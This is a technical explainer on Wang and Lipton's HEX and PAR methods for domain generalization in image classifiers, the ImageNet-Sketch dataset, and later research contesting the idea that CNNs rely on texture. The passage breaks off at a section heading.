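# Haohan Wang and Zachary Lipton on robust image representations, and the ImageNet-Sketch dataset

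## The argument that image classifiers rely on texture and local detail

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "acoustic guitar". During the 2010s the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), in which early layers respond to small patches of the picture and later layers combine those responses over wider areas. Researchers usually measure accuracy on images from the same source as the training images but not used in training. A model can do very well on that measure but fail on other kinds of pictures, for instance on drawings if it was trained on photographs. Such a difference between training and test data is called distribution shift.

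In 2019 Haohan Wang of Carnegie Mellon University was first author of two papers that traced part of this failure to texture and small local details. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* introduced HEX, a method that projects out the part of a network's output that texture can explain. Wang wrote it with Zexue He of Beijing Normal University and Zachary Lipton and Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon, and it was an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019. The second paper, *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, introduced PAR, which penalizes a network when small patches alone reveal the label, and ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. Wang wrote this paper with Songwei Ge, Lipton and Xing, and it appeared at NeurIPS 2019.

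### Domains, domain labels and gradient reversal

A domain is a kind of image with a common style or source, such as photographs or sketches. In domain adaptation, developers know which new domain the model will be used on and usually have some unlabeled images from it. Domain generalization is harder, because the model must work on a domain even though its training included no examples from it. A common test is PACS, a collection of seven object classes in four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three domains and test it on the fourth.

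Most domain generalization methods of the time needed domain labels, which identify the domain each training image comes from. These labels let a method compare the domains and favor whatever they share. Real datasets often mix many unrecorded sources, so Wang's two papers do without domain labels. The ICLR abstract of *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* calls this setting "unguided domain generalization".

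ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 classes. AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is the baseline on PACS in both papers.

Both papers also borrow a training technique called gradient reversal, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, a label predictor works out the object class from those numbers, and a side classifier works out the domain from the same numbers. Ordinary training would adjust the extractor so that both predictions improve. Ganin and Lempitsky placed an extra layer in front of the side classifier. It leaves the numbers unchanged on the way forward, and on the way back it multiplies the correction signal (the gradient) by −λ, where λ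 is a strength that the developer sets. If $L_y$ is the error on object classes, $L_d$ the error on domains, $\theta_f$ the extractor's parameters and $\mu$ the step size, each training step becomes

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

The side classifier keeps getting better at detecting the domain, while the extractor keeps removing the traces that the classifier depends on. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a fuller account, describes the intended result as features that still separate the object classes but no longer differ between domains.

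Wang's papers keep this mechanism but change what the side classifier predicts. In one variant tested alongside HEX, it predicts a description of the image's texture. In PAR, it predicts the object class from a single patch. Neither prediction needs domain labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in the second paper that the technique has weak theoretical support, because the theory researchers usually cite for it does not guarantee success on a new domain and sometimes guarantees failure.

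### The argument

The first paper opens with a classifier for facial expressions. Every training image labeled "smile" may show a smiling person, but people might also smile more outdoors and frown more in airports, so the background helps predict the label. A training procedure that rewards only correct answers does not discourage the network from using the background. Held-back images from the same collection will not expose the problem, because they contain the same correlation. The problem appears when someone photographs a smile in an unfamiliar place. People cope easily with such changes. Wang and colleagues remark that most viewers would agree on which astronauts were smiling in photographs taken on Mars.

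The second paper gives the example of tortoises and sea turtles. A careful observer would tell them apart by the shell and feet. A tortoise has a domed shell and short, bent feet, while a sea turtle has a flat shell and fin-like feet. But most photographs show sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the water or sand around the animal also predicts the label, even though a tortoise in the sea is still a tortoise. The argument is that a feature can predict the label in the training data but be irrelevant to what the object is, and that its link with the label can break at test time. The paper's term for such features is "superficial statistics".

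Both examples involve backgrounds, but neither method targets backgrounds as such. The first paper targets texture, meaning fine, high-frequency surface patterns. The second targets the broader category of local patterns, meaning any information available from a single small patch. Fur is both a texture and a local pattern, and so is sea water, which connects the turtle example to the methods. A patch of uniform orange has almost no texture, but it may reveal a goldfish, as may a short piece of distinctive outline. Neither method would cover an indoor scene that a viewer can recognize only from the arrangement of its furniture.

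Each method also needs people to say in advance which features are superficial. Wang and colleagues call it the essential assumption of the first paper that a model that depends less on aspects already known to be superficial will depend more on those that matter. In the second paper, they assume that large-scale structure, rather than isolated patches, makes an object what it is. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Citing a 2010 result by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, they state that adaptation to new data is impossible without some restriction on how the training and test data are related. If the link between images and labels can change in any way, the old data carry no information about the new link. Wang and colleagues also accept that PAR can lower accuracy on familiar data when local patterns do predict the label.

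### The evidence behind the diagnosis

Both papers cite an experiment from Jo and Bengio (2017), *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*. Jo and Bengio wanted pairs of datasets that show the same objects but differ in their surface statistics. They took CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and SVHN (house-number digits) and split each image into its spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail. One filtered version kept only the lower frequencies. Another deleted each frequency with a probability of 10%, using the same random pattern for every image. Jo and Bengio judged by eye that the objects were still easy to recognize. They then trained networks on one version and tested them on all three, meaning the original and the two filtered versions.

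On CIFAR-10, a 200-layer network trained on the original images made errors on 5.2% of original test images and 23.4% of low-frequency ones. The same network trained on randomly filtered images made errors on 5.9% of randomly filtered test images and 34.2% of low-frequency ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. A 92-layer network had practically the same gap, so extra depth did not reduce it. On SVHN the largest gap was about 8 points.

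The results for a network trained only on low-frequency images fit the argument especially well. It misclassified 7.1% of those images and 6.4% of the originals. Broad shapes were therefore enough for the task, but networks with access to fine detail still came to depend on it. Training on all three versions together cut the largest gap to about 2 percentage points, but Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network any concepts. They thought it more likely that the network had adapted to three kinds of surface statistics, and that another filter might open a new gap. The experiment measures sensitivity to frequencies in very small pictures, which is related to sensitivity to texture but not identical to it.

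The more famous evidence, which the second paper cites, comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues. They first showed people and networks silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse. But the networks had never seen such pictures, so they might have failed because the style was unfamiliar rather than because they relied on texture. Any test on sketches, including ImageNet-Sketch, has this ambiguity. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another, to give photographs of objects the textures of other classes, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. This cue-conflict test had 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories. The whole study, which included eight other experiments, collected 48,560 trials from 97 people.

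When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 31.2% for GoogLeNet. AlexNet, the baseline in Wang's experiments, had the weakest texture preference of the four networks, with 42.9% of these answers matching the shape.

Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each picture had the texture of a randomly chosen painting. The share of its choices based on shape rose from 22% to 81%, which suggests that the preference for texture comes more from the training images than from the architecture. They also tested networks that can use only small squares of the image and not their arrangement. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet photographs, against 92.9% for an ordinary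 ResNet-50. On the repainted images, its accuracy was 10.0%. The result on photographs is the most direct evidence for the second paper's claim about local patterns. It shows that tiny patches of ImageNet photographs carry a great deal of information about the label, but not whether an ordinary network, which can use the whole picture, depends on that information.

### A test that removes one feature at a time

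The texture diagnosis was widely accepted until Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged the cue-conflict test. They had three objections to its design:

- The texture images carried more than texture. Color and pieces of outline came along with them.
- The style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from all over the image received far more texture than shape.
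- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also objected, more basically, that the test measures which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, rather than how much it depends on each cue in ordinary pictures. A network can follow a cue in the test because that cue is conspicuous.

Burgert and colleagues measured dependence on each feature by weakening one feature at a time and recording how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that largely preserves edges, and removed color by converting images to gray. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall arrangement of the object, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up its parts, which they call local shape. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same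 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from written class names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Texture smoothed | Overall arrangement disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
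| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when most of the texture was removed, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. People kept 98% and 76%, respectively. A modern training recipe, with stronger regularization and more varied training images, raised the same network's 28% to 62%, so the weakness is not inherent to the architecture. Better training did not fix it in every network, though, since EfficientNet kept only 24%. The figures also depend on scoring. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above one half. When they accepted the network's top choice instead, the 28% rose to 36%. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62%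 of its accuracy under texture smoothing and 24% under local shuffling. Texture therefore mattered more than it did in the 16 easy categories, but still less than local shape.

These results weaken the first paper's premise more than the second's. If CNNs relied mainly on texture, smoothing it away should have reduced accuracy the most, and it did not. The second paper's claim covers every kind of local pattern, including fragments of outline as well as fragments of fur. The standard network also kept 83% of its accuracy when the nine large pieces of a picture were shuffled, so it depended little on the overall layout.

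The evidence still only partly supports the second paper. The images were 224 pixels wide, so each piece of the 6-by-6 grid was about 37 pixels across. Most patches much smaller than that would have survived the shuffle intact, and a network that relied on them should have kept its accuracy. The drop to 28% suggests reliance on parts of intermediate size, larger than the patches on which PAR acts in a network's first layer. People also lost almost no accuracy when the overall arrangement was wrong, so networks are not unusual in managing without it.

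Burgert and colleagues list several limits of their study. Shape, texture and color overlap, and the study's filters weaken a feature without eliminating it. Shuffling blocks of an image creates artificial edges that may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble the test, which could inflate the results of networks trained with them. The comparison with people used brief exposures and few categories.

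They also repeated the suppression tests on networks trained for other kinds of images. Networks for satellite and aerial images depended heavily on texture, and those for medical images depended heavily on color. These results bear on the assumption in both of Wang's papers that texture is superficial. In an aerial photograph, the texture of a field or a housing estate is a large part of what makes it that class, so a method that removes texture would remove information needed to classify the image.

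### Replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that shuffling and smoothing may do unequal damage. If shuffling destroys more of the information that separates a cat from a dog, accuracy will fall further whatever the network relies on. They therefore measured the damage independently of the networks, using a fixed set of hand-designed image features. They computed the ratio $J$ of the features' spread between categories to their spread within categories, and defined the damage as $1 - J_{\text{altered}}/J_{\text{clean}}$. They also replaced shuffling with smooth warping, to avoid artificial edges, and used Gaussian blur to suppress texture. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy to blur than to warping, which again indicates that they rely more on texture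 than on shape.

Jiang and colleagues say that this conclusion holds only for their chosen alterations, models, images and measure. Their choice of Gaussian blur matters in particular, because it softens outlines along with texture. Burgert and colleagues found that it preserved shape less well than the edge-preserving filter in their own main experiment (0.66 against 0.80, where 1 means no loss). Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore be a loss of shape.

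In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further faults in the cue-conflict images. People who tried to name the textures in them agreed poorly, scoring 0.29 where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. On a replacement set of cleaner shape and texture images, agreement on textures was 0.80. A standard ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49, almost exactly even, on the new ones. The new set uses ten classes that people recognize by shape and ten that they recognize by texture, so the results show that the network can use both cues when each is clear. The results are weaker evidence about the mix of cues in everyday photographs. Kim and colleagues also criticize Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture.

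As of late 2026, the strong claim that CNNs mainly see texture no longer has secure support, and whether the opposite claim holds depends on how researchers disrupt shape. Some researchers have adjusted their wording accordingly. *The Shape of Events* (2026), a paper on training classifiers to use edges, describes a cue-conflict result as a shift of preference towards shape rather than a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

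### What makes a feature spurious

These experiments all concern which features networks use. Later in 2019, Lipton returned to the question of why a network should not use a feature that predicts the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) cite both Jo and Bengio and the cue-conflict study, and observe that "the beach is not what makes a seagull a seagull". They point out that ordinary statistical learning has no way to express this objection, because it treats all predictive features alike. They instead use causality to define a spurious association as one that arises from confounding, such as a common cause, rather than from one thing affecting the other. As a rough test, an association is spurious if the label would still apply after changing only the feature, as it would if a seagull were moved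 indoors.

They applied the idea to text, without using the formal mathematics of causation. Paid workers rewrote movie reviews to turn negative ones positive and positive ones negative, keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessary, as instructed. Anything the workers left unchanged, such as the film's genre, then appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted either. A recurrent network trained on original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of rewritten ones, where guessing would give about 50%. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of original reviews and 92.0% of rewritten ones correctly.

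Like HEX and PAR, the approach relies on human judgment about what is relevant, but it collects that judgment one example at a time, so nobody has to declare a whole family of features, such as texture, superficial in advance. Collecting the edits is laborious. The study, which also covered pairs of sentences, used more than 500 workers and cost about $10,800, and repainting a photograph is far harder than rewriting a review.

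## Removing texture by projection

Wang and colleagues built HEX by adding a side branch to the network that computes a standard description of texture, then training the network on the part of its output that could not be predicted from the branch.

### Counting neighboring pixels

The description is the gray-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM), a tool from the 1970s that counts pairs of neighboring pixel values. To build one, choose a direction, such as one step to the right. If $A_{r,c}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$, then

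$$G_{k,l} = \sum_{r,c} I(A_{r,c}=k)\, I(A_{r,c+1}=l)$$

where $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each entry is the number of places where a pixel of brightness $k$ has a pixel of brightness $l$ immediately to its right.

Take a 3-by-3 checkerboard of 0s and 1s, with rows 010, 101 and 010. It has six horizontal pairs, three of 0 followed by 1 and three of 1 followed by 0:

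$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the bottom two rows gives 010, 010 and 101. The checkerboard is gone, but each row still contributes the same pairs, so the table is unchanged. Counting vertical pairs would detect this swap but miss a reordering of the columns. A GLCM records how often two brightness levels sit side by side, but not where, so it captures a lot about texture and little about shape.

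Wang and colleagues wanted a description that captures an image's texture but not the object in it, so they compared the GLCM with two other classic descriptions. SURF describes distinctive points in an image, and LBP (local binary patterns) compares each pixel with those around it. On a mixture of four collections of digit pictures, a classifier using the GLCM identified the collection 95.2% of the time but the digit only 16.4% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. The figures were 80.9% and 56.3% for SURF, and 52.7% and 17.9% for LBP. The GLCM's advantage was less clear on digits altered with ten frequency filters. A classifier using LBP identified the filter more often (55% against 49%), but it also identified the digit 71% of the time, against 22% with the GLCM.

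### A trainable version

An ordinary GLCM follows a fixed counting rule, so it has nothing to train. The neural version, NGLCM, replaces the counting with arithmetic that gradients can pass through. It first reduces the image from 256 brightness levels to 16. For each pixel it takes the brightness $a$ and the difference $d$ between that pixel and its neighbor, which together carry the same information as the pair. It then compares $a$ with 16 trainable thresholds $\phi_a$ and $d$ with 16 others, $\phi_b$, and clips each result to lie between 0 and 1:

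$$s(a;\phi) = \min(\max(a-\phi,\,0),\,1), \qquad G = s(a;\phi_a)\, s(d;\phi_b)^T$$

The product adds up the results over all pixels and gives a 16-by-16 table.

According to Wang and colleagues, this table is equivalent to the ordinary GLCM, apart from order and scale, if the thresholds sit just below the brightness levels, at $n-\varepsilon$ for each level $n$. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Toward Robust Machine Learning by Countering Superficial Features* (2021), repeats the claim. It does not hold as written. A pixel of brightness exactly $n$ contributes only $\varepsilon$, while every brighter pixel contributes 1, so the entries are cumulative counts of everything above a level. Negative differences also disappear, because clipping turns them into 0. For the six pairs of the checkerboard, the formula gives

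$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3\varepsilon \\ 3\varepsilon & 3\varepsilon^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and no reordering or rescaling turns this into the table above. The three pairs of 0 followed by 1 have vanished.

The mistake barely affects the experiments, because in practice the thresholds move freely during training. But it means the link with the GLCM cannot guarantee that NGLCM captures only texture. Wang and colleagues tested this on the same mixture of digit collections. They trained NGLCM and an ordinary one-layer network (an MLP) to recognize digits, then checked what a simple classifier could predict from each network's output. The classifier identified the digit only 14% to 16% of the time from NGLCM's output, compared with 45% to 53% from the MLP's. It identified which collection an image came from about equally well with either output (69% to 74% for NGLCM and 69% to 75% for the MLP). NGLCM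 is thus poor at recognizing digits even when trained to do so, but its accuracy is still above the 10% expected from guessing, so its output contains some information about the object.

### Projecting the texture out

The next step is to combine NGLCM with the main network. Let $h$ be the features that the main network extracts from the images, and $g$ the output of the texture branch, which is the NGLCM table passed through a small network. The last layer, $f$, turns features into one score per class. HEX computes three versions of its output:

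$$F_A = f([h, g]), \qquad F_G = f([\mathbf{0}, g]), \qquad F_P = f([h, \mathbf{0}])$$

$F_A$ uses both sets of features, $F_G$ uses only the texture features, and $F_P$ uses only the main network's features. Each is a matrix with a row for every image in the minibatch (the group of images processed in one training step) and a column for every class.

HEX then removes from $F_A$ whatever $F_G$ can explain, using ordinary linear regression. For class $k$, take the column of scores $F_A^{(k)}$ and find the weights $\beta$ that minimize $\lVert F_A^{(k)} - F_G\beta \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta = (F_G^T F_G)^{-1} F_G^T F_A^{(k)}$. The part left over, $F_A^{(k)} - F_G\beta$, is the regression residual. Doing this for all classes at once gives

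$$F_L = \left(I - F_G (F_G^T F_G)^{-1} F_G^T\right) F_A$$

A case with three images and a single class shows the effect. Let $F_A = (3,1,2)$ and $F_G = (1,1,0)$. Their dot product is 4 and the dot product of $F_G$ with itself is 2, so $\beta = 2$ and

$$F_L = (3,1,2) - 2\,(1,1,0) = (1,-1,2)$$

The dot product of $F_L$ and $F_G$ is $1 - 1 + 0 = 0$, so they are orthogonal. Plain subtraction would give $(2,0,2)$, whose dot product with $F_G$ is 2, so part of the texture signal would remain. During training, HEX compares $F_L$ with the correct labels and adjusts the main network, the texture branch and the last layer together.

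The formula works only if the minibatch contains more images than there are classes. With fewer images, $F_G^T F_G$ has no inverse. With equal numbers, $F_G$ can usually fit any set of scores exactly, so the residual is zero. This condition is easy to meet with the seven classes of PACS, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes and would require minibatches of more than 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues also derived a version for smaller minibatches, based on heteroscedastic regression, from which HEX takes its name. They found it slow and sensitive to noise, and recommended larger minibatches.

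Orthogonality is also a weaker condition than statistical independence. If the texture scores for three images are $(-1,0,1)$ and the remaining scores are $(1,-2,1)$, the dot product is zero, but each remaining score can still be computed from the texture score $x$ as $3x^2-2$. Projection removes linear relationships, like the one in the earlier example, but leaves curved ones like this. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, proved that the two conditions are equivalent when both models are linear and their inputs follow a normal distribution, but neither assumption fits a deep network trained on photographs.

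At test time HEX ignores the texture branch and predicts with $F_P$. This is faster than using $F_L$, and it keeps the prediction for one image from depending on the other images in the minibatch. But the scores in $F_P$ never go through the projection. If the last layer is linear, then, constants aside, $F_L$ is the part of $F_P$ that texture cannot explain. Training rewards only that part but does not directly penalize the rest, so the network can still use texture in its predictions.

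Wang and colleagues also tested gradient reversal as an alternative to projection. Their version, ADV, trains $F_P$ to predict the class and to carry no information about $F_G$. A variant, ADVE, acts earlier in the network, where a side network predicts the texture description $g$ from the features $h$.

### Experiments in the 2019 paper

The first full test followed the paper's opening example of smiles and backgrounds. Wang and colleagues took pictures of six animated characters showing seven expressions and added seven backgrounds. The background was correlated with the expression in the training and validation images, at ten strengths from 0 to 0.9, but unrelated to it in the test images. The researchers chose each final model by its validation score, without using the test images. As the correlation grew, most methods lost accuracy, while HEX and ADV stayed relatively stable. When the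 researchers replaced NGLCM with an MLP, accuracy fell faster. They think that the MLP had also learned about the expressions and that the projection then removed that information.

They next applied Jo and Bengio's surface patterns to handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained on two of the three versions (original, low-frequency and randomly filtered) and tested on the third. In the harder setup, digits 0 to 4 had one pattern in training and digits 5 to 9 had the other, so the pattern helped predict the digit. HEX had a clear advantage in the hardest case, where the test images were randomly filtered. Across the three cases of this setup, however, a network with the texture branch but no projection did about as well as HEX, so some of the benefit may come from having a separate branch to absorb the texture. When the patterns were unrelated to the digits, the version with an MLP in place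 of NGLCM did best overall.

The Office collection has 31 classes of object in three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam images and DSLR images. The researchers trained small networks on SURF features from two domains and tested them on the third, using an ordinary GLCM as the texture description. HEX beat the plain network when Amazon was the test domain (14.7% against 11.2%), but lost on DSLR (34.3% against 40.5%) and webcam images (37.8% against 40.0%). Wang and colleagues argue that this pattern favors HEX. They say webcam and DSLR images have similar backgrounds, so a network that uses the background has an advantage when it trains on one and is tested on the other, but not when it is tested on Amazon, where the backgrounds are different. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and it rests on one win at very low accuracy. Predicting with $F_L$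 instead of $F_P$ had made no significant difference on the synthetic data, but on Office it reduced accuracy to between 5.5% and 21.6%.

HEX did better on two standard tests of domain generalization. For rotated MNIST, the researchers rotated 1,000 digits by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, and tested on each angle after training on the other five. HEX averaged 95.8%, against 95.3% for the next-best method, CrossGrad, which uses domain labels. HEX scored below earlier methods only at 75 degrees. Rotation changes which pixels are horizontal neighbors, so a GLCM can detect it, even though it isn't a change of texture in the everyday sense.

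On PACS, HEX nearly matched Fusion, a method that uses domain labels and combines three copies of AlexNet, one for each training domain. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test domain | AlexNet | Fusion | ADV | HEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 63.3 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 66.8 |
| Cartoons | 63.1 | 66.8 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Photos | 87.7 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| Sketches | 54.0 | 60.1 | 55.5 | 56.3 |
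| Average | 67.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 |

HEX came this close without domain labels and at a third of Fusion's size, which was a good result in 2019. The results for individual domains fit the theory less well. Sketches have the least texture of the four domains, so a network that no longer relied on texture should have gained most there. But HEX gained 2.3 points on sketches and 6.6 on cartoons, and three rival methods that used domain labels beat it on sketches. The training procedure may partly explain this. Wang and colleagues had trouble training all of AlexNet with HEX, so they first trained it normally, then froze the lower layers and applied HEX only to the top classifier. The network could therefore reweight the features it already had but not learn new ones. With much stronger base networks, accuracy on PACS has since risen to an average of roughly 87% to 93% for the methods compared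 in *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (2026).

### Limits and later tests

Wang and colleagues name three weaknesses. First, NGLCM picks up some information about the object, which HEX then removes, so accuracy drops slightly on ordinary MNIST. Second, accuracy sometimes fluctuates dramatically during training. Third, training can settle on a trivial solution in which $F_G$ contains nothing meaningful, so projecting it out changes little and HEX behaves like the plain network. The training objective encourages this because it rewards accurate residuals, and a texture branch that explains nothing leaves all the useful signal in place. Adding a term that rewards $F_G$ for predicting the label is meant to prevent this, but it made no significant difference on the synthetic data. The developers have also conceded that HEX is hard to apply elsewhere, especially in larger experiments,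 because they designed it for the kind of feature that NGLCM can handle.

Other researchers soon used HEX as a baseline, mostly in tests where nearly all training images of a class share an irrelevant feature. In the digit tests, for example, almost every training image of a given digit has the same color, but the test images don't follow this pattern. The table compares HEX with a plain network in some of these tests, with results in percent. "Matching images" are the training images that follow the misleading pattern.

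| Study | Test | Matching images | Plain network | HEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahng and colleagues | Digits on colored backgrounds | 99.0–99.9 (average of four levels) | 51.2 | 18.0 |
| Nam and colleagues | Colored digits | 95.0 | 77.6 | 70.4 |
| Nam and colleagues | Colored digits | 99.5 | 35.3 | 41.4 |
| Nam and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 45.2 | 21.7 |
| *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* | Colored digits | 99.5 | 35.2 | 30.3 |
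| *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 39.4 | 16.0 |
| *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* | Colored digits | 99.5 | 34.8 | 42.3 |

Bahng and colleagues attribute their result to NGLCM not capturing color. That explains why HEX did not help, but not why it lowered accuracy. Even on test images with the same color pattern as the training images, HEX averaged 74.1% accuracy, compared with 100% for the plain network. Their HEX code is unavailable. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, tried to reproduce the study but could not repeat this comparison, although Bahng's team told them the implementation was exactly as in the original work.

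HEX wasn't built to handle color, so the CIFAR-10 results are more damaging. In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam, Cha and colleagues paired each class of object with one type of image corruption, which they describe as a texture bias. HEX scored below the plain network at every level of bias they tried. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) reports the same result, and HEX also trailed on that paper's other two datasets, colored digits and faces. The gap is smaller in Wang's thesis, where HEX averaged 63.6% and a plain ResNet 63.9% on CIFAR-10 test images with altered colors and textures.

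The later results most favorable to HEX come from *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022), where it beat the plain network in 8 of 12 settings, often by a point or two. That study reports the best test accuracy from each run, which favors a method whose accuracy fluctuates during training. On colored digits with 99.5% matching images, its plain network scored within half a point of the one in the 2021 study, but its HEX score was 12 points higher. Differences in how researchers implement, train and score HEX can evidently matter more than the gains it was meant to produce.

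## Penalizing what a small patch can predict

HEX needs a ready-made description of texture to project out, but patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR) does not. PAR's side classifier predicts the object from one small patch at a time, and Wang and colleagues use gradient reversal to make those predictions fail.

### One prediction per location

The first layer of a CNN outputs a vector $z_{ij}$ of $c$ numbers at each location $(i,j)$ in an $m$ by $n$ grid. Each vector depends only on the small patch of the image around its location. The side classifier is a single layer of weights that turns each vector into a probability for every class. It uses the same weights at every location, an operation known as a 1-by-1 convolution. Sharing the weights keeps the classifier small. It also helps the classifier find predictive patterns, because a patch of fur or water can appear anywhere in the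 picture.

Let $y$ be the correct label, $\phi$ the side classifier's weights, and $p_\phi(y \mid z_{ij})$ the probability that the side classifier gives to the correct label at location $(i,j)$. Its loss on one image is

$$L_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p_\phi(y \mid z_{ij})$$

A loss near zero means that single patches reveal the label. Let $L_{\text{main}}$ be the ordinary loss of the whole network, $\delta$ the parameters of the first layer and $\theta$ those of all the later layers. Training pursues two objectives, each averaged over the training images:

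$$\min_{\delta,\theta}\; \left(L_{\text{main}} - \lambda L_{\text{patch}}\right), \qquad \min_{\phi}\; L_{\text{patch}}$$

The first objective makes the whole network accurate and the side classifier inaccurate, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the side classifier's inaccuracy. The second objective makes the side classifier as accurate as possible.

Suppose there are two classes and four locations, and $\lambda = 1$. The side classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at one location, which has a distinctive patch, and 0.5 at the other three. The loss is 0.105 at the first location and 0.693 at each of the others, so the mean is 0.546. If the first layer changes so that the distinctive patch also yields 0.5, the mean rises to 0.693. The change lowers the first objective as long as $L_{\text{main}}$ rises by less than the difference, 0.147. A rise from 0.20 to 0.30 would be small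 enough, but a rise to 0.40 would not. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit would be only 0.0147.

The first layer could briefly push the loss higher still by making the side classifier confidently wrong. But the side classifier keeps learning, and with two equally common classes it can always get a loss of 0.693 by predicting 0.5 everywhere. The first layer can therefore raise the loss lastingly only by making the vectors uninformative.

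PAR lets the network use information that appears only when it combines patches. For example, in pictures with two patches, each black or white, the class might depend on whether the two match. If each patch is equally likely to be black or white in both classes, neither patch predicts the class alone, but together they determine it. Wang and colleagues want the network to learn such patterns, which they call global concepts.

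### Three variants and the order of training

A side classifier with a single layer of weights can detect only simple relationships between a vector and the label. Later layers of the network might still find information that it misses, much as curved relationships survive the projection in HEX. Wang and colleagues therefore tested PAR-M, a variant with a three-layer side classifier. In PAR-B, the side classifier receives a 3-by-3 block of neighboring vectors, which widens the patch. PAR-H applies the penalty to the network's second layer, where each vector represents a larger patch more abstractly.

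In every version, the researchers first train the network without the penalty, either until it converges or for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data), and then add the penalty. They say this order is important in networks such as AlexNet and ResNet. It also lets developers apply PAR to a network that someone else has already trained.

### No guarantee from theory

Lipton had co-written one of the papers behind the second paper's warning about domain-adversarial training. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) examined the usual theoretical argument for this training, which comes from Ben-David and colleagues. The argument bounds the error on a new domain by the sum of three terms: the error on the training domain, the difference between the two domains' features, and the lowest combined error that a single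 classifier could reach on both domains. Adversarial training reduces the first two terms but can increase the third in the process.

Their example has equal numbers of cats and dogs in the training domain, and 75% cats in the new one. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must predict "dog" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the training domain will therefore call half of the new pictures dogs, although only a quarter are, so its accuracy on the new domain cannot exceed 75%. In general, if $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ are the shares of one class in the two domains, such a classifier's error on the new domain is at least $|\rho_S - \rho_T|$. It can fail even when the shares are equal, because the features of cats in the new domain could match those of dogs in the training domain.

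PAR never compares domains, so this bound does not apply to it. But no theorem guarantees that PAR will work on a new domain either, and it has a similar conflict. If two breeds of dog differ only in their coats, removing all information about breed from the first layer's patch features leaves later layers little to distinguish them by. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues found its main argument counterintuitive because a patch showing a face may be enough to identify a person.

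### Altered digits and small photographs

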